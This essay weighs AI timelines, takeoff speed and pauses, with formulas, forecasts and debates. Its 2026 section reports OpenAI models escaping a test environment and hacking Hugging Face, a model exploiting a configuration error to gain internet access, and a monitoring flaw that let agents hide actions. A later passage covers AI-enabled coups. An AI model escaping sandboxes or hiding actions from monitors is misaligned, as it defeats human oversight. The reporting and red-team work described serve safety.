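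However, a slow takeoff gives more companies and governments time to build powerful AI. One commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* thought this serious enough to prefer the opposite combination, long timelines with fast takeoff. The commenter worried most that researchers wouldn't solve the technical problem in time and that competitors would feel pressure to deploy unsafe models. Long timelines give researchers more time to solve the problem, and a fast takeoff leaves less time for competitive pressure to grow.

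Another commenter replied that a slow takeoff would produce warning shots, which could persuade governments and companies not to rush. The first commenter doubted that this would outweigh the extra competition. Both effects are plausible, and their balance depends on which part of takeoff is slow. As the second commenter pointed out, slowing down just before AI becomes very dangerous is worth much more than slowing down earlier.

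### Whether an early AGI would make takeoff slower

In 2023, the few companies at the frontier were all Western, and most acknowledged the risks of AI. They also needed so many chips that outsiders could tell who was training large models. Hadshar and Lintz thought these advantages might fade as profits attracted new developers, staff left to start rival companies, and Chinese developers caught up. But they allowed that future developers might be more cautious if understanding of the risks spread.

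Trying to reach AGI quickly can itself make coordination harder. One commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* accepted that short timelines might help developers coordinate, but only if they were seriously trying to. The commenter thought OpenAI had both shortened timelines and intensified the race by releasing ChatGPT. Scott Alexander gives similar examples in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic then matched OpenAI's language models within months. The small number of developers in 2023 was an opportunity to coordinate, but hurrying wastes it if every advance brings in more competitors.

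Altman's claim about overhang is also doubtful. Another commenter on the forum post objected that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have a lot of room to increase their use of computing power. Davidson's 2023 estimates of how much room remained support this. A reply suggested Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, hardware might be so good that a small cluster or even a laptop could run AGI. An early AGI would therefore have fewer chips to run on, but its developers could expand their share of them faster. Altman is right only if the smaller supply of chips matters more than the faster expansion.

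In Alexander's version of the argument, if researchers look hard for better algorithms now, they will have found most of the easy improvements by the time AI is slightly smarter than people. Further progress would then require much bigger computers, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. If researchers hold back, an AI might find the easy improvements itself and become far more intelligent without anyone noticing.

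Even if early AGI and slow takeoff tend to occur together, hurrying may not produce a slow takeoff. Developers can speed up their own work, but one commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. A commenter on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made a similar point with two thought experiments. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years, AGI would arrive 20 years later, but takeoff speed would not change.

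Speeding up AI development would slow takeoff only if a bottleneck held AI back later and developers sped up everything except that bottleneck. If chips are the bottleneck, for example, better algorithms and more spending on existing chips might help, but building more chip factories would not. A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* similarly observed that the overhang argument favours faster progress only when higher spending causes it. Someone who accepts the argument could still try to slow AI in other ways, such as persuading companies to publish less of their research.

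The commenter who objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff still favoured acceleration, based on these guesses about humanity's chance of survival:

| Type of world | If companies accelerate | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take off fast and is hard to make safe | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter and AI is only tricky to make safe | 50% | 5% |

If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 3% to 25%. With these numbers, it would be worthwhile even if the second world had only a 3% probability. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed jump from 5% to 50%, for which the commenter gave no evidence. If acceleration instead added 5 percentage points in the second world and subtracted 10 in the first, it would be worthwhile only if the second world were more than twice as likely as the first.

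### The value ratio

The value ratio, V, is how much a month during takeoff is worth for safety work, compared with a month before it. If hurrying uses up b months before takeoff and adds d months during it, the trade is worthwhile when

V > b / d

One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post estimated b and d by considering a pause. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, and the commenter guessed that hardware matters about as much as better algorithms. A six-month pause would then gain six months now but lose three months later. By the same reasoning, hurrying by six months would gain three months of takeoff, which is worthwhile if V is above 2. Another commenter guessed that V is about 10 for alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people intend. If both guesses are right, the three extra months are worth as much as 30 earlier ones. But if hurrying doesn't lengthen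 takeoff at all, d is zero and hurrying isn't worthwhile however high V is.

Alexander reports that the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 in roughly a year, though he thought the change was too big. The new date would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. If a year during takeoff is worth ten years before it, losing those 12 years would be worthwhile only if it added more than 14 months to takeoff.

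The ratio is high if the most useful work requires AI that is dangerous but still manageable. Alexander observes that nobody in the 1970s could have learned to control advanced AI by studying industrial robot arms. Researchers could learn much more from AI slightly smarter than people, which might also do some of the research itself. Political attention also raises the ratio, because governments tend to regulate in response to problems they can see. An alarming accident five years before superintelligence would leave time for a serious response, but one five months before might not.

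The ratio is low for work that takes years and builds on earlier results. *Are short timelines actually bad?* gives the example of transparency research, which studies how AI systems work internally. Researchers had done much of it on very small models, some able to run on a laptop. GPT-3 was already good enough for experiments on deception. Alignment researchers told Alexander they had plenty to do with existing models. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. If so, the ratio falls as existing models become more useful to study.

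Institutions benefit from time both before and during takeoff. Officials may pay attention only once takeoff has begun, but they also need time to draft laws, negotiate agreements and train inspectors. If they begin that work beforehand, they can do much more with each month of takeoff.

The same is true of research. *Are short timelines actually bad?* cites an estimate that the number of technical safety researchers was growing by 28% a year. At that rate, the field would be 3.4 times as large after five years. If takeoff started five years sooner, fewer than a third as many researchers could make use of it, unless the growth depended on AI progress. Some of it probably did, since impressive AI attracted students and gave them problems to work on.

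*Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agreed with Altman that short timelines with slow takeoff are the safest combination, but still favored slowing AI down in 2023 because takeoff had already begun. These views are consistent, since slowing down once takeoff has started adds the more valuable months instead of using them up. Someone can therefore accept all four premises and still think AI development should no longer be hurried.

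### What has to go right later

Hadshar and Lintz were least sure of the fourth premise, since neither had technical expertise. They thought leading developers might slow down together once tests revealed dangerous abilities, either for long enough to solve alignment or until they could agree on a longer slowdown. AI could help with alignment research, because checking a proposed solution may be much easier than inventing one. Language models might also be easier to align than the AI that researchers once expected, which would have learned to win games from scratch and known little about human values.

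One commenter doubted that people could evaluate an AI's abilities once it was smarter than they were. This is also a serious problem for the third premise, because a month of takeoff is very valuable only if researchers can trust what they learn from their experiments.

Alexander was more worried about the companies. He described an argument that a careful developer with a two-year lead should keep going at full speed, then use up its lead just before AI becomes dangerous. The developer would have to gain the lead, keep it, and then give up the products and profits the lead made possible. If it failed at any stage, people would have lost the time before takeoff and gained nothing.

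He also thought OpenAI's releases were too close together for the gradual adaptation it said it wanted. The company released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. A company committed to gradual adaptation would wait after each release until researchers and the public had learned what they could from it. But a commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* pointed out that OpenAI had described postponing GPT-4's release to avoid accelerating AI.

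### Altman's chip plans and OpenAI's later position

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. Journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that the plan contradicted the statement from a year earlier, because more chips would increase the overhang Altman had warned about. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the full amount, but he calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

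One commenter on the forum version of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* defended Altman's chip plan. If developers use new chips immediately, no unused supply builds up, and they can learn about problems as they expand. The commenter compared this with a world where nobody invests in AI for 20 years but the cost of computing halves every two to three years. Hardware that costs $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody could suddenly train a very powerful system with it. AI chips are also specialised, so those designed for today's models might not run a very different kind of AI.

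A critic replied that this was the wrong comparison, because Altman was deciding whether to build more chip factories when OpenAI was already doing well, not whether people should invest in AI at all. The critic was right about this. Faster growth in computing power makes takeoff faster in both Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model. There may be other reasons to build the factories, but slowing takeoff is a poor one. Lovely later commented that his criticism had held up, since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

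OpenAI's later statements put more emphasis on when to slow down. In 2023, the company already thought that developers might need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced ones might agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches recursive self-improvement. It also says that leading developers should agree on shared safety principles, and that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it.

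The stage OpenAI had in mind wasn't distant, since it thought its systems were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to being an AI researcher. The statement is compatible with the "safest quadrant", because a slowdown at that stage would lengthen takeoff. But it requires developers to choose a slow takeoff, whereas the earlier argument relied partly on a small overhang. It also doesn't specify a test that would trigger the slowdown. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist went further in 2026 and called for a voluntary slowdown.

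### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Waiting for safer AI also loses lives, because about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the risk that AI kills everyone. He takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people already alive.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

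(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much the medical breakthrough extends life. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A second model allows for waiting. Let p₀ be the risk if AI is launched today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Let m₀ be people's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ their risk afterwards (1/1,400). The waiting time that gives the highest life expectancy is

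t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because people gain little by waiting if it improves very slowly and don't need to wait long if it improves very quickly. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years.

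Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until AGI exists and a pause before its full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and get help from it. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about another year. It would then continue at roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years before becoming very slow.

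Suppose safety work reduces risk by 10% a year before AGI, and at a rate of 70% a year just after it arrives. A month at the start of the pause then does as much to reduce risk as 11 months of work before AGI, which is a value ratio of 11. After the first year or so of the pause, the ratio would fall to about 1, and eventually below it. A high value ratio at the start therefore justifies hurrying only to gain the first part of the pause.

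In many of the settings Bostrom tried, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is worth reaching AGI sooner to have a pause. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach resembles OpenAI's preferred combination of short timelines and slow takeoff, except that the slow part comes from choosing not to deploy a finished system.

The short recommended wait depends heavily on the person-affecting view. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would replace people's yearly risk of death in the formula with the yearly risk of an extinction unrelated to AI. Suppose this risk is 0.1%, and superintelligence would reduce it to almost nothing. If the initial AI risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formula then gives a wait of 29 years instead of eight months.

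In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic thought the calculation ignored almost every moral and practical problem, and expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 at the time and thought the race to superintelligence threatened his chances of reaching 65, so concern for people already alive doesn't automatically favour speed.

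Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could make things worse. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause on its own, because this requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is currently only a few months ahead. That might cover the brief period of very rapid safety progress, but not the year of fast progress after it.

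## Whether delaying AI makes takeoff faster

A delay makes takeoff faster if it stops one input to AI progress while others build up, and if developers can quickly use the accumulated inputs once the delay ends. Many delays don't meet both conditions. AI Impacts considers it far too strong to claim that slowing AI always causes faster progress later, since raising the price of computing power, for example, doesn't leave developers with a stock of unused chips.

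The table compares delays by what they stop. Takeoff here runs from AI that can do much of AI research to superintelligence.

| What the delay stops | What keeps building up | Likely effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs, until the limit suddenly ends | Chips, money and better algorithms | Faster |
| Larger training runs, under a limit that stays or rises slowly | Better algorithms, and chips for running AI | Uncertain, and slower if the limit also covers running AI |
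| Chip production | Better algorithms and money | Slower |
| Algorithm research | Chips and money | Faster |
| Deployment | Capability that only developers can use | Little change in capability, faster impact on release |
| Research that AI already does | Chips, and ideas that AI could test quickly | Longer in total, but perhaps faster after the pause |

### Limits on training runs

If a government limits the size of training runs, how the limit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. AI Impacts lists several ways it could end suddenly. It might expire, a court might find it illegal, or the government might repeal it after a foreign rival's breakthrough. Companies might also evade it by moving abroad. A rule that permits larger runs once they pass safety tests would avoid a sudden end.

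A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers paused, a project with a tenth of their computing power could match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years for the project with a tenth of the computing power. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Regulators would still have to tighten the limit over time to keep capabilities from rising.

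This weakening has one advantage. Developers who reach AGI under a fixed limit must use better algorithms, which leaves fewer easy improvements for automated researchers to find. But chips outside the training run keep accumulating. One commenter on the AI Impacts post estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. If the limit covers only training, the first developer to build AGI may have far more chips for running copies of it than without the delay. That could cancel the benefit of having fewer easy improvements left.

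### Limits on chip production

Fewer chips at the start of takeoff mean fewer copies of AI and fewer experiments. Ending a limit on chip production wouldn't quickly increase the supply, because a new cutting-edge factory takes years to build. Manufacturers could recover faster only if the limit had left finished factories idle.

Chips are also easier to restrict than algorithm research. Carlsmith points out that a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, and that large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithm research needs no distinctive buildings or equipment apart from chips for experiments. If governments limit chip production but not research, AGI will probably arrive when chips are scarce and algorithms are already fairly efficient, both of which make takeoff slower.

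Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use controls on computing power to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. He doubts they could do so for decades, because secret projects would keep finding better algorithms and so need fewer chips each year.

### Why halting algorithm research could backfire

A halt to algorithm research has the opposite effect, because chips and money accumulate while software improvements remain undiscovered. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) explains this with three sources of possible progress: investment in training, hardware efficiency (computation per dollar) and software efficiency (capability per unit of computation). The model adds their logarithms, so a tenfold gain in any of them raises capability by the same amount.

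Takeoff begins when capability reaches a threshold equivalent to 10³⁶ operations of training, and ends when developers have used up all three stocks. Because the threshold is fixed, developers who use less of one stock before takeoff have to use more of another. If they spend ten times as much on training, they can reach it with software a tenth as efficient. More software improvements are then left for takeoff, when AI can find them quickly. Software is the largest of the three stocks and the fastest to use up.

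Greater investment also increases the number of AIs doing research. In the model, a developer with 100 times the money trains an AI ten times larger on ten times as much data. If training takes the same number of days, the new supercomputer can run ten times as many copies of the trained AI. These copies duplicate some of each other's work, so they produce only about 3.2 times as much research (the square root of ten). The speed at which AI uses up the software stock therefore rises with the fourth root of investment, so sixteen times the investment doubles that speed.

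The post compares a baseline with a case where developers use up the investment stock three times as fast before takeoff. Peak speed rises from 24 to 52 tenfold increases in effective compute per year. Without the effect of extra copies of AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28, so those copies account for most of the increase. These figures are illustrative because several inputs are arbitrary, including the assumption that takeoff makes the basic rate of progress a hundred times faster.

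In this model, spending more on training to reach AGI sooner can make takeoff faster, just as a badly chosen pause can. This is a problem for the argument that developers should reach AGI soon to get a slow takeoff, although an early AGI might come with a slower takeoff for other reasons. The result does not apply to long timelines if developers would reach maximum investment before takeoff anyway. In that case, investing early would give researchers longer to study capable systems without changing takeoff speed.

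One commenter objected that the investment stock grows. The stock depends on what share of the world's AI chips the largest training run uses, and spending on those chips was doubling every couple of years. If developers use up the stock quickly, it has less time to grow, so the model underestimates the benefit of raising spending early.

The objection weakens the result but may not reverse it. Suppose the slower path delays takeoff by four years, which makes the largest training run four times bigger. By the fourth-root rule, AI would use up the software stock about 40% faster on that path. The hurried takeoff would then be roughly 1.5 times as fast as the delayed one, instead of a little over twice as fast. A longer delay would narrow the difference further.

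Faster investment growth also makes takeoff faster in Davidson's model, which supports the direction of the result but not its size. The post says it may overestimate the effect of extra copies, since the first AI able to do research may be expensive to run.

### Withheld deployment

Companies can delay the use of AI without delaying its development. If they keep training new systems but don't release them, they lose revenue and data from users. But they can do research on the chips that would have served customers. These effects work in opposite directions, so withholding AI probably changes the speed of technical progress less than a limit on training or research does.

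The effect on everyone else could be much more sudden. If a company withholds its AI for two years and then releases the latest version, customers and regulators face two years of progress at once. Carlsmith lists this kind of build-up as one way restraint could do harm, because people would not have adapted to the progress already made.

Companies can keep some of the benefits of deployment without releasing a model. AI Impacts suggests that sharing unreleased models with safety researchers would preserve much of their value for research. Demonstrations of alarming abilities could also help governments prepare, though most social adaptation seems to require people to use AI widely.

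### Slowing down after AI takes over much of the research

A pause during takeoff can make takeoff longer but its last part faster. Suppose takeoff would last a year, and developers stop for six months halfway through. They gain chips during the pause, so they finish the second half in four months instead of six. Takeoff lasts 16 months, four months longer than without the pause, but people have two fewer months to deal with the most capable systems.

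The last part might not speed up if developers also stop adding chips, or if they use the pause to set rules that keep progress slower than is technically possible. One commenter on the backfire model argued that technical constraints determine takeoff speed only when nobody controls development. A pause could help governments and companies gain that control.

A pause this late is harder to maintain. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up in under three months instead of over two years. It would need enough chips to run the automated researchers, which is a reason for any agreement to cover running AI as well as training it.

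Carlsmith also wants restrictions to allow AI to work on alignment. This would make each month of the pause more useful, but inspectors would have to distinguish alignment research from work that makes AI more capable, and the two often overlap.

### How much of a delay survives

The AI company Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that people worried about unaligned AGI shouldn't speed up progress, even to reduce an overhang. A reply, apparently by Christiano, roughly estimated that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI only about half a year closer, because progress also depends on investment, chips, trained staff and products. Better AI speeds these up too, but by less than a year.

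Applied in reverse, the estimate implies that a year's pause would delay AGI by only about half a year, because developers would recover the other half through faster progress later. However, the effect of a pause may not mirror that of an acceleration. For instance, a company might cancel chip orders during a pause and then have fewer chips to catch up with.

The estimate lies between full catch-up, where the pause causes no lasting delay, and no catch-up, where all progress after the pause comes a year late and takeoff speed stays the same.

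Some evidence suggests that faster progress afterward would make up less than half of a delay. In the same discussion, a researcher described unpublished data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance did not seem to slow the progress that followed. The analysis was preliminary and the dataset small. There is also no clear historical example of a technology catching up rapidly after an externally imposed pause.

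The reply made an exception for simple techniques such as chain of thought. Avoiding them is a particularly poor way to slow AI, because developers can add them quickly once they decide to.

### A break-even test for pauses

Even if a pause makes takeoff faster, it may still be worthwhile. Suppose it lasts P months and a fraction k of it survives as net delay, so that the end of takeoff comes kP months later. People gain P months during the pause but lose (1 − k)P months afterwards. Let f be the fraction of those lost months that would have fallen in takeoff, and w the value ratio (V in the earlier formula). If a month of the pause is worth as much as any other month before takeoff, the pause gains more than it loses when

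(1 − k)(fw + 1 − f) < 1

With k = 0.5 and w = 10, a 12-month pause makes people lose six months later on. If f = 0.1, only 0.6 months of that loss come out of takeoff, and the whole loss is worth 11.4 ordinary months. The left side of the test is then 0.95, so the pause is barely worthwhile. If f = 0.2, the loss is worth 16.8 ordinary months and the left side is 1.4, so the pause does more harm than good.

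The next table, also with w = 10, shows the largest share of the lost time that can come from a shorter takeoff before the pause stops being worthwhile.

| Fraction of the pause that survives (k) | Largest worthwhile share lost from takeoff (f) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 100% |

The reply to Conjecture assumed all the lost time comes out of the more valuable later period, which gives a break-even value ratio of 2, as in the earlier estimate for a six-month pause. The reply put the value ratio for late safety work much higher than 2, but still concluded that speeding up AI in 2023 was probably harmful on balance. These two claims are consistent if much of the lost time would have come before the most valuable period.

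The kind of delay affects both k and f. If developers use up a stock of chips soon after a limit ends, and takeoff is still years away, they make up most of the lost time before takeoff. If a ban on algorithm research leaves easy improvements for automated researchers to find, much more of the lost time is made up during takeoff, which shortens it.

A pause passes this test more easily once takeoff has begun, because the months gained are then also worth w. The w cancels from both sides, so the pause is worthwhile if it causes any net delay, provided that later months in takeoff are worth no more than those gained. If the final months are worth much more, a pause can cause a net delay and still not be worthwhile.

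The test assumes that people can use the time gained, but Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment research may stall when capability work stops. Before GPT-3, she writes, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and mostly worked on theory and philosophical arguments. If a month of pause is worth only half an ordinary month, the right side of the test falls to 0.5, and the pause with a score of 0.95 becomes a clear loss. This objection is weaker for a pause that lets researchers keep using existing models.

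The test also counts months without considering how dangerous each one is. A faster peak might overwhelm safeguards that would have worked at a slower pace. The test leaves out the deaths that advanced medicine might prevent and who gains power during the pause. Carlsmith worries that international restrictions could concentrate power in one project or give authoritarian governments time to catch up. These effects could favor or weigh against a pause, and they could matter more than a few months of safety research.

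### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored those uses case by case.

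Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay of Astra may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI limited large training runs and restricted some research. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

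OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in mid-August, Fortune (2026) reports. They may have turned to smaller experiments while large runs were on hold, and so recovered part of the delay before it ended. But OpenAI's growing computing power could also explain the record.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to frontier research. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still paused until they could meet new security standards. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

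On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk, and the company released it two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips. The release isn't evidence of rapid catch-up, because Astra already existed before the company announced the pause, and OpenAI hasn't published when it would otherwise have released the model.

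Two weeks is also too short to produce a measurable jump. If a company's effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as METR assumes in its model, it grows only about 10% in two weeks. Even if the company recovered all the lost progress, the jump would be hard to detect in benchmark scores.

The new safeguards could have a more lasting effect than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses, so the same chips can do about a sixth less of that work. If the monitoring continues during takeoff, it will slow progress slightly. It would add to the overhang only if the company could suddenly stop it.

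In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. This supports the view that a short pause can be valuable when researchers have capable systems to test, because AI agents could not have done this work years earlier.

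The pause did not settle whether the safeguards were adequate. In October, METR and the research group Redwood disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

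Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a narrower pause. The company halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. There is no public evidence of how much this delayed its models, or of faster progress afterwards.

Rivals kept working during each pause, so the company lost some of whatever lead it had. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A developer that can recover quickly after a pause loses less of its lead.

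In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. If companies agreed to slow their largest training runs but kept buying chips at the old rate, they would still build up an overhang, which they could use if they later abandoned the agreement. Slowing chip purchases as well would make the overhang smaller.

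An agreement to slow down might be more stable than it first appears. In Carlsmith's example, each of two countries expects a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both slow down. Each has a reason to hurry if the other does, but may prefer to slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. They could still fail to cooperate if one doesn't believe in the risk or can't check what the other is doing.

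By late September, outside evaluators were the only measure Anthropic had committed to unilaterally, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would match this commitment. Evaluators don't themselves limit chips, training or research, so they would change takeoff speed only if their findings led a company to slow down.

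## How priorities differ across the four combinations

People who want to reduce the dangers of AI have to choose their projects before they know when takeoff will start or how fast it will be. The start date affects whether slow projects, such as founding a research field, will produce results in time. The speed affects how much people can still do once takeoff is under way, and how many others will be working on the same problems by then.

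### What takeoff speed changes

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (Shlegeris, 2022) argues that a safety researcher's job depends on whether AI is already a big deal just before AGI arrives. If takeoff is fast, the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. Few outsiders will have a reason to work on it, so the people who already worry about existential risk will do most of the alignment research. As in any other field, their task is then to find the technical problems and solve them.

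If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems will appear first in weaker systems, and companies will work on them because they want their products to work as intended. These companies will employ far more researchers than the safety field does, but Shlegeris fears that they won't be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Someone worried about existential risk should therefore look for what the companies will miss, which requires predicting what will be obvious, to whom and when, as well as answering technical questions.

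Shlegeris had changed his mind about some of this work. Researchers had proposed using existing AI systems to help people evaluate new ones, and having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He came to think companies would try simple versions of both ideas anyway, though he was less sure they would develop them as far as possible.

Shlegeris uses "slow" to mean gradual, with powerful AI arriving well before AGI. Part of his slow scenario had come true by 2026, when OpenAI twice paused training because of what its models had done. Even if the rest of takeoff lasted only a year, more companies and officials would be alert to the danger at its start than in his fast scenario, though they would still have little time to act.

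Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, suggest that a slow takeoff might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as came before it. If the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of total effort, an extra project is worth a hundredth as much after people have done a hundred times as much work. Someone who gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance would then get about eleven times as much expected value from preparing for it as from preparing for a slow one, because 0.1 × 1 is about eleven times 0.9 × 0.01.

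They conclude that technical researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff. One commenter asked whether this depends on how hopeful people are about alignment in each case, since a little more work on fast takeoff may achieve almost nothing if success there is nearly impossible. The reply was that this justifies only a modest adjustment, because nobody has a robust estimate of how hard alignment is.

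A strategy can change the odds of a fast takeoff, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against making strategic decisions as though a fast takeoff were certain. For example, drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage someone to build a system capable of it.

Disagreements about policy also often stem from disagreements about how much AGI would speed up technology, as Cotra's *Planned Obsolescence* post points out. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons technology, the country that gets AGI first could probably impose its will on everyone else. Slowing down by a year or two would then give people valuable time to absorb enormous changes. If AGI barely speeds up technology, slowing down would have much less benefit.

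### What the date changes

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. "Leverage" here means how much good a given effort does if a scenario occurs, regardless of how likely the scenario is.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project, but possibly China | The US and China are about equally likely |
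| AI in society | Limited use outside software | A decade of widespread use | Deep integration |
| Progress after automation | Rapid, and driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Safety community | Rich, but without time to spend most of its money well | Time to train people and start organisations | Much more knowledge and money, but perhaps few good ways to spend it |

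Forethought reports that the effective altruism movement, which has supplied many of AI safety's researchers and donors, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large in 2045. The second range is so wide that it is a poor basis for planning, and the movement could die out or change its values.

The world would also change over a long timeline. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, notes that by 2035 a financial crash might have removed today's leading AI companies, China might have its own advanced chip industry, and public opinion about AI might be far stronger. He recommends that people who take long timelines seriously rely less on the details of today's world, spend less time on daily AI news, and be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments.

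### Short timeline, fast takeoff

If an automated coder arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029, people have about two years before takeoff and one year during it. An American company would probably be in charge. Forethought expects no binding international agreement on such advanced AI by then, and no major US government investment in AI safety. The clearest warnings might appear inside the leading company, where few outsiders could see them.

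Work that people can use immediately gains the most. Forethought favours detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already exist. Safety researchers also have unusually close ties to today's leading companies, so the companies are more likely to adopt their ideas. Outreach to school pupils and support for candidates for junior political offices lose much of their value, because neither group would have time to gain influence.

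A fast takeoff also makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A Forethought contributor estimates the risk of a coup at 22% if AI research is automated in 2027 and the US becomes dominant, compared with 7% for 2045. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup of this kind in an established democracy. For example, military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems.

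Rules for how AI behaves are therefore worth writing early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US constitution and the president. The AI's developers should decide in advance what it does if the two seem to conflict. A company can change such rules much faster than countries can negotiate a treaty.

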